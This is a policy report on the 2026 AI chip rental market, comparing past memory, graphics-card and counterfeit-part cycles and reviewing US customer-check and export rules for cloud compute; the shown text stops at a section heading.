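The largest blocks of compute went to AI labs on four- or five-year contracts. According to SemiAnalysis, these deals typically cover 50 or 100 megawatts or more, and 50 megawatts is enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. The labs also kept renewing contracts for their older H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips did not become available for shorter contracts. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese business-news report on SemiAnalysis' latest figures, says that the market for contracts under three years was almost at a standstill for most of 2026. Big labs and hyperscalers could raise money more easily than other buyers, so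 nearly all new chips went into contracts of up to five years, and young AI labs and startups had to wait.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was in a similar position. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy said on a July earnings call that AWS would not be able to meet all demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027 either. By October, AWS had largely sold its 2027 capacity and customers had committed to a significant amount for 2028, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). Jassy has a reason to stress demand, since Amazon must justify $220 billion of capital spending in one year to shareholders, but his claim agrees with what buyers told SemiAnalysis.

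Sellers preferred customers who would commit for years, pay a large part in advance and satisfy a lender. These criteria have nothing to do with whether a customer is dangerous or barred, and they exclude many harmless startups. They may still help identify customers. Neoclouds borrow against their long contracts, so a bank that depends on five years of a customer's payments has its own reason to find out who that customer is. The bank mostly cares whether the customer can pay, but a shell company with no history would struggle to pass. A customer who rents a few servers for a month faces no such scrutiny.

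Long contracts can also put another company between the owner of the chips and their user. SemiAnalysis says that hyperscalers commonly sign for a neocloud's capacity and resell it to an AI lab, because lenders trust the hyperscaler's credit. The neocloud may then know its customer, the hyperscaler, but have no direct relationship with the lab training the model.

### The turn of November 2026

The first clear price cut came from SpaceX, which rents out a large part of the AI data centres it owns. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reposts a Chinese news agency's account of a SemiAnalysis report to clients. SpaceX had lowered the rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid for large ones. Small customers no longer paid the premium they had been paying to get any chips at all.

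Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% less than Ornn's current price. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 gives the same account in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), but both articles rely on the same SemiAnalysis report.

Ornn's prices had also started to fall. The peaks in this table are calculated from the percentage falls in the Chinese account, and the April figure for the H200 from the price gap that Tunguz reported.

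| Chip | Late April 2026 | Autumn peak | Late November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about $3.15 | about $7.80 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $4.95 | about $9.95 | $9.07 | 9% |
| B300 | – | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |

In early December SemiAnalysis added that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had dropped by 10% in November. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026), a Chinese market report, says that this was the first monthly fall for many of these contracts. The 10% is compatible with Ornn's 24%, because the 10% is a one-month change in negotiated contracts and the 24% is measured from the peak of a more volatile market.

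Chips were scarcer than the price falls alone suggest. The B200 still cost almost four times as much as in early March, and the H200 about twice as much as in April. Even the returned H200s, which were discounted and months from delivery, were offered for more than the spring price. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese digest of the price data, estimates that a cloud company could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. In McKinsey's model of a B200, rent takes about 32 months to equal the purchase price, and the owner still makes a modest profit. The two calculations may count costs differently, but the difference is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Rents in November 2026 were well above full cost, so the market was not in a glut by the price test.

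The indices also stopped moving in the same direction. In the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the B200 rose to $9.52, the B300 fell to $10.85, and both older chips became more expensive. Ornn's H200 price is more than double the $2.74 that a different index gave for the H100 in October, although the two chips have the same processor and differ mainly in memory. The H200's extra memory is valuable for running large models, but a gap that large suggests that the indices sample different customers.

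SemiAnalysis thinks the November fall came from new supply rather than weak demand. After months with hardly any deals, there was finally capacity to sell on shorter contracts, and their price was moving to a realistic level. Three sources of supply contributed. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and intends to rent out capacity on short terms. The American remote-access rule had also put about 300 megawatts back on the market, enough for some 144,000 chips if all of them were GB300s.

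SpaceX also had its own reasons to move first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that either side can end SpaceX's rental contracts on 90 days' notice, and that a large delivery of new Nvidia chips is due in 2027. A provider in that position would rather accept $11 now than risk empty clusters next year. CoreWeave and other providers with customers on five-year contracts can wait longer.

### Two markets, or two delivery dates?

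Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, claimed that rents were falling for small clusters and rising for large, fast-linked ones. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that he put the dividing line at roughly 5,000 GPUs and said SpaceX's average rent per GPU was still going up.

There is little independent data to test Musk's claim, because the published indices sort prices by chip and contract length, not by the size or wiring of the cluster. Some indirect evidence supports it. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* (2026) quotes Jassy telling the podcast that AWS had "largely sold out all the big chunks" for 2027. He also said that AWS always kept some capacity for on-demand customers. The five-year deals that absorbed most new chips were also for large clusters.

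Other evidence doesn't fit. Anthropic gave up 50,000 H200s, ten times Musk's dividing line, and SpaceX was offering them below the market price. SemiAnalysis says that buyers can now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and can negotiate the rent. The 10% fall in November included GB300s, which are among the most tightly linked chips on the market. SpaceX's price cut only brought small clusters down to the price of large ones, ending a premium for small customers. Some small customers also had trouble finding supply. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to get even ordinary on-demand machines from AWS and other providers.

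The age of the chips and the delivery date seem to matter at least as much as size. For example, SpaceX wanted to rent GB300s to run its AI model Grok so that it could keep the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training, but Musk would only consider chips that were already switched on. In early December 2026, the scarce good was probably a large, fast-linked cluster of the newest chips that a customer could use immediately. Older chips, smaller clusters and deliveries in 2027 were becoming easier to get. If that is right, the split may be temporary, and frontier-scale clusters could become easier to rent during 2027.

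### What the split means for the three tools

While the split lasts, the shortage is in the largest clusters, where regulators most want it. The developers who can train frontier models are few, well known and bound by long contracts, so a government could find out who holds most of these clusters by reading a small number of agreements. A newcomer cannot rent an equivalent cluster for three months.

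A small cluster can still reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Egan's run of 10²⁶ FLOP needed 48,000 H100s for 60 days. At the same efficiency, 5,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. They would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too long to be attractive when better chips arrive every year. Blackwell chips would roughly halve both times, while slow links between the chips would lengthen them. Plentiful small clusters could therefore add unfamiliar developers to the EU's list but leave a list that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP almost unchanged.

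Pressure on customer checks is greatest in the part of the market that is loosening, and it begins long before rents are low. In the refusal model of the previous section, a provider with 1,000 GPUs, a rent of $2 and a 20% chance of finding a replacement had an expected loss of $10.5 million from refusing a customer. If the rent is instead $11, about the middle of SpaceX's new range, and the running cost is still $0.50, an 11% chance that the chips will stand idle for the year is enough to produce an expected loss of about $10 million. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $18 million. Because an empty cluster is so expensive when rents are high, the first doubts about finding tenants may weaken checks more than a much deeper glut would.

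Debt adds to the pressure. According to the Chinese account of SpaceX's price cut, smaller neoclouds depend on short rentals and old chips, and they borrow against their GPUs. When rents fall, they can borrow less against the same GPU. Lenders were already becoming cautious in November, when CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to a record low and the financing arm of the server maker HPE said it did not lend to specialised AI cloud startups. Some neoclouds may therefore behave like companies in a glut, with little to lose from a future fine, even while chips are still scarce by most measures.

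The long contracts also affect who will have spare chips in a general glut. A lab that signed for five years in 2026 must pay until 2031 whether or not it needs the capacity. The cloud company will have no idle chips and no reason to relax its customer checks, but a lab with unused capacity will want to sublet it. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports, citing brokers, that some startups are already quietly subletting. A customer-check rule that binds only cloud companies might therefore miss many of the companies with the strongest motive to accept any customer.

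### Will 2027 bring a glut?

Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate from June that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up 43% from 16.3 million in 2026, after a 61% rise from 10.1 million in 2025. These figures understate the growth in computing power, because each new generation of chips is faster. They may overstate the growth in what customers can rent, because chips need data centres with power. The digest by 中财网 warns that shipments could exceed the space in data centres. Surplus chips would then sit in warehouses instead of being rented out, so cloud providers' customer checks would not apply to them.

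Demand is harder to judge because two common measures of it moved in opposite directions in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) contrasts rising GPU rents with falling prices for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. From late August to late November, Ornn's B200 rent rose by 48% while the price of Anthropic's tokens nearly halved. An AI company can't keep paying more for chips and charging less for their output unless its software becomes efficient fast enough to make up the difference.

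The data on customers' spending are mixed. Ramp, which handles payments for tens of thousands of American businesses, found that their spending on tokens rose by 42% in July and then by only 1.5% over August and September together. In mid-November it was 12% higher than a month earlier. Ramp's customers are a small part of world demand, and these figures exclude the labs' own research, which also uses a lot of compute.

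Informed people disagree about whether supply will outgrow demand. A senior trader at Goldman Sachs called excess supply the greatest medium-term risk, ahead of shortages of power or permits. The server maker Dell expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, and CoreWeave's chief executive also thinks demand is growing faster than the industry can build, though both companies have a financial interest in customers believing this. Regulators therefore have good reason to plan for both a glut and a shortage.

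### What prices leave out

Rental prices do not indicate how many chips are idle. SemiAnalysis considers occupancy a better measure of demand than price in the on-demand market, but providers rarely publish it. Vast.ai is a partial exception. *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions* (2025) counted the free and rented A100s on that marketplace every half hour for ten days and found that availability changed constantly. The study was meant to help customers schedule small jobs cheaply, and data from that kind of marketplace do not indicate how full a hyperscaler's largest data halls are. Late in November, The Information reported unsold servers as well as falling rents. Servers that have not yet been installed do not appear in any rental index.

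Chips under contract can be idle too. A lab that reserves a cluster for five years and uses half of it looks the same in the price data as one that uses all of it. Some tenants who kept their on-demand machines through the price rises of early 2026 may have been hoarding them, and hoarded chips can return to the market suddenly when their holders become less anxious.

Prices also do not show who the tenants are. Ornn's index would treat a university and a shell company identically if both paid $9 an hour for a B200. If a barred customer paid a premium, an index built to reject unusual prices might discard the deal that would interest an investigator. A private sale outside the usual channels would not enter the index.

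## Past chip cycles and where surplus and scarce chips went

Other kinds of chips have gone through full cycles of shortage and glut, and there is some evidence of who ended up with them. The main question for a regulator is whether the chain of custody, the record of who has held a chip since it left the factory, stayed intact.

### Why chip markets swing

A new memory-chip factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Demand can change within weeks. Until a new factory opens, makers can do little except raise or lower output at existing ones. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Memory Mania*, report that factories run at about 95% of capacity in a strong boom and as little as 50% in a bad slump.

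Companies also tend to build at the wrong time. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket*, interviewed Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s. About three years earlier, when the memory industry was losing money, an executive told Shih that he was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start a new factory. Shih now thinks the executive should have started it then.

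High fixed costs then make the slump worse. Like the owner of an idle GPU, a factory owner does better to keep producing as long as chips sell for more than the cash cost of making them. Output can even grow during a slump, because makers keep upgrading their production methods. Patel and colleagues cite a recent Samsung process that gets about 70% more memory from each silicon wafer than a process two generations older.

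The mid-1990s were a typical case. Windows computers needed about four times as much memory as their predecessors, and memory makers could not meet demand in 1993 and 1994 even with most factories at full capacity. Companies announced roughly 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, and memory prices then fell by more than 60%. Before that crash, about 20 significant companies made DRAM, the main working memory of computers. After several more cycles, only three or four are left. Busts have therefore made chip manufacturing easier to monitor, whatever their effect on chips already sold.

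### How double-ordering hides real demand

Buyers make the swings larger by ordering more than they need. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 chips a month and ten buyers need 120 each, or 1,200 in total. The factory divides its chips in proportion to orders, so each buyer gets 100. To get a bigger share, one buyer places the same order with two distributors. Soon every buyer does this, and the factory's owner sees orders for 2,400 chips a month. The owner expands capacity to 1,400 a month, which is 200 more than the buyers need.

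| Stage | Capacity | Orders | Deliveries | Chips used | Change in buyers' stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, honest orders | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Shortage, double orders | 1,000 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| New capacity opens | 1,400 | 2,400 | 1,400 | 1,200 | +200 |
| Buyers use up their stocks | 1,400 | 800 | 800 | 1,200 | −400 |

After six months at the third stage, the buyers have 1,200 surplus chips. They cancel the duplicate orders and spend three months using up the surplus. The factory's sales drop by 43%, and it runs at 57% of capacity, although the buyers have needed 1,200 chips a month throughout.

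Patel and colleagues write that during the pandemic, buyers placed double and triple orders throughout the memory supply chain, and that makers struggled to tell panic buying from real demand. A regulator who used order books to predict where chips would go could likewise count one cluster twice, and would not learn of the mistake until buyers cancelled the extra orders.

### Memory: the glut of 2023 and the shortage of 2026

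At the start of 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025). Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) reports that the American memory maker's revenue fell 49% in fiscal 2023, to $15.5 billion, and that it had an operating loss of $4.8 billion. Micron started almost 30% fewer wafers than at its 2022 peak. The market was back to normal by 2024.

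Most of this surplus seems to have stayed with companies that were already in the business. Micron describes customers working through excess stock, then some of them buying extra chips because prices were too low to last. In one quarter, its shipments of flash storage chips rose by more than 40% while prices fell. Micron doesn't mention new kinds of owner, though a manufacturer rarely sees what its customers resell. Even without resale, stockpiling makes sale dates a poor guide to when computing power becomes available, because a customer can put a chip to use a year or more after buying it.

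The shortage that followed was far larger. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, which implies that average prices rose to roughly 4.5 times their earlier level. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found a similar rise in retail prices, with a common 32-gigabyte kit up 363% in a year.

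DRAM prices rose more slowly in the autumn, but buyers got no relief. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) forecasts that contract prices will rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, compared with about 60% in the second. Industry sources in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters.

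Nobody knows how long the shortage will last. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, sees little chance of supply meeting demand before late 2028. The head of SK Hynix has put the date at 2030. Both companies sell memory, so they may have an interest in predicting a long shortage. Shih calls the boom the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude" and expects the usual crash once new factories open, in late 2027 or 2028 at the earliest. Burke and colleagues think chipmakers may have found a way to dampen the cycle by signing longer and larger contracts with fewer customers.

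The shortage has affected custody in two opposite ways. One is that memory makers have begun to question their buyers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that the three now ask customers to disclose their end customers and order volumes. They want to catch hoarders and double-orderers, not protect public safety, but a know-your-customer rule would collect much the same information. The makers could demand it without any law because buyers had nowhere else to buy DRAM.

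Buyers without direct supply from the big three memory makers have turned to other sources. Some device makers buy old stock from company warehouses, remove the memory and mount it on new circuit boards, according to TrendForce. TweakPC's *Speicherkrise zwingt Smartphone-Hersteller zu gebrauchten RAM-Chips* (2026) reports that phone manufacturers are considering reconditioned chips. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* mentions reports of hoarding by everyone from street traders to major manufacturers. Small laptop and phone companies have started testing incoming memory for fakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

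So the makers probably know more about their big customers than they did in 2023, while a growing share of the remaining trade passes through people they have never heard of. No one has published figures on the size of that trade, but it is likely small compared with direct sales because three makers supply nearly everything.

### Graphics cards after two cryptocurrency crashes

Surplus graphics cards spread much more widely than surplus memory. From about 2016 to 2022, people bought gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid users for calculations that secured its records. Miners could use anything from one card in a bedroom to thousands in a warehouse. When the price of Ethereum rose, cards sold out and resellers often charged double the list price. Miners sold their cards when the price fell and mining no longer covered the electricity bill.

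Graphics cards were in surplus after two falls in the price of Ethereum, and each surplus took roughly a year to clear. The price first dropped from about $1,400 in January 2018 to less than $100 that December, and Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2019 was 45% lower than a year before. The second fall began in late 2021. In September 2022 Ethereum also switched to a system that needs no mining, which almost immediately ended the cards' main use for miners.

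Miners sold their used cards to gamers, small dealers and one another, largely through auction sites and online marketplaces. Neither Nvidia nor any government kept a register of the buyers, so probably nobody knew where the cards went. Even when the cards were new, outsiders could not easily tell whether miners or gamers were buying them, because both bought the same products from the same shops. In 2022 the American securities regulator fined Nvidia $5.5 million for not telling investors how much mining had added to its gaming sales in its 2018 financial year.

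Part of the surplus became more concentrated, however. CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto. After the first crash it bought cards cheaply from failing competitors, and in 2019 it changed its name and began renting out computing power. This made monitoring easier, because cards that had belonged to several struggling firms now belonged to one company with contracts, invoices and a customer list. But it also made customer checks slightly harder, since it added a provider to a market that a few large cloud companies had dominated.

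CoreWeave's later AI business runs on data-centre chips that it bought new. Its experience from mining, in running large numbers of GPUs and finding cheap power, was more important to that business than its old gaming cards. Other miners have since leased their sites to AI companies, even though specialised Bitcoin-mining machines are useless for AI. After a crash, the buildings and grid connections may matter as much as the chips.

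### The general chip shortage of 2020–22

The pandemic shortage affected almost everything with electronics in it, from cars to medical devices. It is the best-documented case because the American government asked companies what they had in stock. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need* reports the results of a survey that the department launched in September 2021. More than 150 companies answered, including nearly every major chipmaker. The median buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days. According to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip*, this figure covers only the 160 parts that companies found hardest to buy.

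Stocks that low could not absorb delays. The U.S. Department of Commerce cited an estimate that carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected in 2021 and lost more than $210 billion in revenue. Buyers typically reported demand only 17% higher than in 2019, but most chip factories were already running above 90% of capacity, so even a moderate increase was enough to deplete stocks.

Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reports that the survey found no evidence of hoarding. Buyers could still have placed the double and triple orders that Patel and colleagues describe. In the invented example above, double-ordering adds nothing to anyone's stock until new capacity opens. The survey was also voluntary, and a company that was hoarding chips had little reason to disclose it.

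Deliveries eventually caught up with the inflated orders, and buyers who had been short of chips then had too many. Micron said in September 2023 that most makers of computers, phones and cars had normal memory stocks again, but that data-centre operators would need until early 2024. A chip shortage or glut therefore seldom affects all buyers equally at the same time. The AI rental market was similarly split in late 2026.

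The Commerce Department's survey is also a small precedent for monitoring. Officials collected useful data from a large part of the industry within about four months. But they asked only after the shortage had shut down car factories, and the survey measured how many chips companies held. It did not trace where individual chips came from or went.

### Brokers and counterfeit parts

A buyer who can't get a part from the manufacturer or an authorised distributor can try a broker. In *2024 Numbers Crunch*, Smith of ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect electronic parts, describes purchasing staff who face shortages and impatient customers, look for parts online and risk receiving fakes. Reports of counterfeits are useful to governance because each one marks a break in the chain of custody. Whether the part is a copy or a genuine old chip with a new label, its paperwork is wrong.

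If scarcity drives buyers to bad sources, reports of suspect parts should rise during shortages, and some do. ERAI recorded 165 suspect capacitors during the 2019 capacitor shortage and only 6 in 2024, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*.

The totals fit less well. ERAI counted 768 suspect or faulty parts in 2022, which it described as a marked increase over the previous three years, and 786 in 2023. There were therefore fewer reports in 2021, when the chip shortage was worst, than in 2022, when it was easing. Some of the 2022 reports may concern parts that buyers acquired in 2021 and tested later. The total rose to 1,055 in 2024, but 248 of those were fan assemblies that the American government reported in one batch. Without them the total is 807, close to the 2023 figure.

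In 2025 the total fell to 748 while worldwide chip sales rose by about 26%, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*, possibly because high-end AI components, which made up much of the growth, are difficult to fake. In 2024, ERAI received more than twice as many reports about parts that authorised sellers had in stock as about current parts with long waiting times, but this comparison is hard to interpret because companies also buy far more of the parts that are easy to get. The ERAI figures support a link between scarcity and fakes for particular parts but not for the market as a whole.

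The reports are also a poor measure of how many fakes exist. Independent distributors and test laboratories submitted about 80% of the 2025 reports, and the original chipmakers only 4%. When ERAI traces a reported part back to its seller and asks where the seller got it, the seller will not say 32% of the time, according to an interview in SMT007 Magazine (2024). A regulator tracing a chip through the same kind of broker could expect similar refusals, at least without the power to compel an answer.

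The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested such brokers. *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how GAO investigators invented a company with an owner, employees, a website and an entry in the government's register of contractors. They applied to join three online platforms that sell military-grade electronic parts. One platform admitted them without all the documents it had asked for. Another admitted them after they supplied the documents and some made-up references. The third rejected them even though they had supplied everything. None contacted the references.

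The investigators then requested 16 parts. Seven had genuine part numbers but were rare or no longer made. Five had genuine part numbers but a date code later than the end of production, so no authentic example could exist. The last four had invalid part numbers. In all, 396 sellers replied, 334 of them in China. Among the sellers with the lowest prices, GAO chose the first one that gave enough information to complete a purchase.

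None of the 16 parts was legitimate. A laboratory classed all 12 parts with genuine part numbers as suspected counterfeits, and sellers also filled orders for four parts that had never existed. A solvent removed the surface of one chip and exposed traces of a different manufacturer's name and part number. Scratches on another suggested that it had come out of a working device, although GAO had asked for new parts. Two sellers with different company names gave the same payment details.

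GAO warns that its sample can't be used to estimate how common counterfeits are. It made only sixteen purchases, and choosing the cheapest offers for unobtainable parts made fraud likely. The investigation also took place in 2011 and 2012, outside any general shortage. It is most useful as evidence of what happens when a buyer wants something that no authorised seller can supply, as is the case for customers legally barred from buying AI chips.

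The platforms' treatment of the fake company may be the more useful result for compute governance. All three had a membership check, but two collected the names of referees and never called them. A compute provider could satisfy a badly written customer-check rule in the same way.

### From loose parts to AI servers

Gluts and shortages can both leave regulators without a record of who holds which chips. Surplus graphics cards went to thousands of new owners, and parts shortages created business for brokers. After a glut, most of the untraced chips probably go to ordinary people who wanted cheap hardware. In a shortage, brokers' customers are those whom regular sellers cannot or will not supply, and they may include the buyers a regulator most wants to find. There could therefore be many more untraced chips after a glut than in a shortage, with less risk from each.

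AI chips differ from the chips in these past cases, mostly in ways that make them less likely to scatter. A gaming card works in an ordinary desktop computer, but Nvidia sells its GB300 chips mainly in liquid-cooled racks of 72. At 50 megawatts per 24,000 chips, one rack needs about 150 kilowatts including cooling, which is more than 100 American homes use on average. Very few buyers on an auction site could power one. A frontier-scale cluster would also need thousands of matching chips and fast links between them, and brokers tend to sell small mixed lots. In GAO's purchases, chips advertised as one batch differed internally.

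Older AI hardware is easier to move to new owners. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, and ordinary fans can cool it. Small companies, universities and private buyers could run one or several. These servers are too small for frontier training but, like small rented clusters, can run a stolen model. In a glut, they are likely to reach the second-hand market first, because owners replace their oldest chips when rental prices fall.

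Ownership also matters. Miners owned their cards, so they sold them when they lost interest in mining. Leading AI developers mostly rent, and when a developer gives up rented chips, as Anthropic did with its H200s, the record of who owns them stays accurate. That record is more likely to become inaccurate when an owner goes bankrupt or a cloud company disposes of an old generation of chips.

Demand for AI computing is also unlikely to vanish as suddenly as demand for Ethereum mining did. Miners lost the main use for their cards when one piece of software changed. If a chatbot company fails, a bank or research laboratory can still use its AI chips. The owner will often have time to find a buyer with a data centre, and such a large sale leaves contracts, freight records and a new electricity bill.

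## Customer-check rules for the cloud: the legal and enforcement record

The dealers who sold used graphics cards after the cryptocurrency crashes had no legal duty to find out who was buying them. Since 2024 the United States has tried four times to require companies to find out who is buying or renting AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued all four texts, but companies have had to comply with only the two from 2026.

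| Date | Market at the time | Main duty for rented compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | End of the first shortage | American providers identify all foreign customers and report large training runs | Proposal only |
| January 2025 | Falling rents | Some foreign chip buyers promise not to rent outside a list of trusted places | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
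| January 2026 | Rents starting to rise | Chinese buyers of certain chips screen and list their remote users | Took effect at once |
| November 2026 | Shortage, with the first price cuts | Foreign data centres need a licence to rent large amounts to Chinese companies | Took effect, with 90 days for existing customers |

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for four years Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 legal opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS repeated this conclusion in 2014. On that view, no controlled item is exported when a customer in Beijing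 logs in to use a chip in Malaysia. But the seller would have needed a licence if the same customer had wanted to buy the chips for its own building in Malaysia.

### The 2024 proposal: identify every foreign customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined two presidential orders. President Trump had ordered identity checks in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to others before investigators could trace them. In October 2023, President Biden added a requirement to report AI training.

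An American cloud provider would have had to verify the identity of its foreign customers and make its foreign resellers do the same. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists the data the provider would have had to collect: names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers, internet addresses and the beneficial owners of each account. If a foreign customer wanted to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's security practices. The Commerce Department could then have ordered providers to restrict a particular customer, or all customers from a particular country.

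These orders would have worked slowly. In an analysis published in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch 2024), Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, noted that providers would have 180 days to comply with a restriction. That is long enough to complete the 60-day training run in Heim and Egan's example three times. The proposal also set no FLOP threshold for the training reports. It described the models mainly by their possible abilities and a size of at least "tens of billions" of parameters, so a provider could not tell in advance which customers to report.

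Most objections concerned the breadth of the identity checks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, argued that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include blogging platforms. It also pointed out that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. The Commerce Department had estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition cited a survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each review.

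Cost is a strong objection to checking every customer but a weak one to checking only those who rent large clusters. A $4,500 review would cost far more than a hobbyist spends on an hour of server time. It would add less than 0.03% to the $17.5 million bill for the contract in the earlier refusal model, which covered 1,000 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour. Egan and Heim had proposed checking only customers above a compute threshold, which would have avoided most of this expense.

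The coalition's other main argument was that the checks would not work. It quoted the president's telecommunications advisory committee, which had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, likewise supported the goal but called the proposed methods ineffective. This evidence concerns hacking, which requires a cheap server for a short time. A large training run takes weeks and thousands of chips, so the provider has much longer to investigate. But Fist argued that a customer who can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for forged documents and shell companies.

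Some commenters warned that foreign customers would leave for providers outside the United States. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the training reports until allies adopted similar rules. In early 2024, the risk of customers leaving was probably lower for large AI clusters than for ordinary servers, because three American companies had about two thirds of the world market and chips were scarce everywhere. The risk would be higher in a glut, when foreign providers have chips to spare.

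Allison and Triolo thought that complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop the rule, and expected a final version by the end of 2024, but none came. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports, but his own 2021 order still provides a basis for the identity checks.

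### The AI Diffusion Rule: limits on countries and their cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide, capped how much computing power many countries could import, and controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

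The rule also covered renting chips through the cloud. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, buyers in certain transactions had to promise not to transfer the chips outside 18 trusted places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and not to give anyone elsewhere cloud access to them. If a shipment's total processing performance (TPP) was above 253 million, BIS had to receive the promise before the chips left. TPP, the US export-control measure of a chip's power, is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the filing duty began at about 16,000 H100s.

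The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025) strongly objected that officials had written the rule without formally consulting companies and had ignored "market realities". It also rejected the government's claim that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected.

According to GAO, companies had to start complying with the rule by 15 May 2025. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned whether buyers would have kept their promises about cloud access. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the US withdrew a draft replacement, which would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world.

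Politics explains the fate of these rules at least as well as the price of compute does. The market favoured buyers in 2025, so the timing fits the prediction that companies with chips to sell will lobby successfully for looser controls. But a new president had also taken office, and foreign governments had protested. The draft for worldwide permits disappeared in March 2026 even though on-demand H100s were sold out.

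### January 2026: a China rule that depends on American supply

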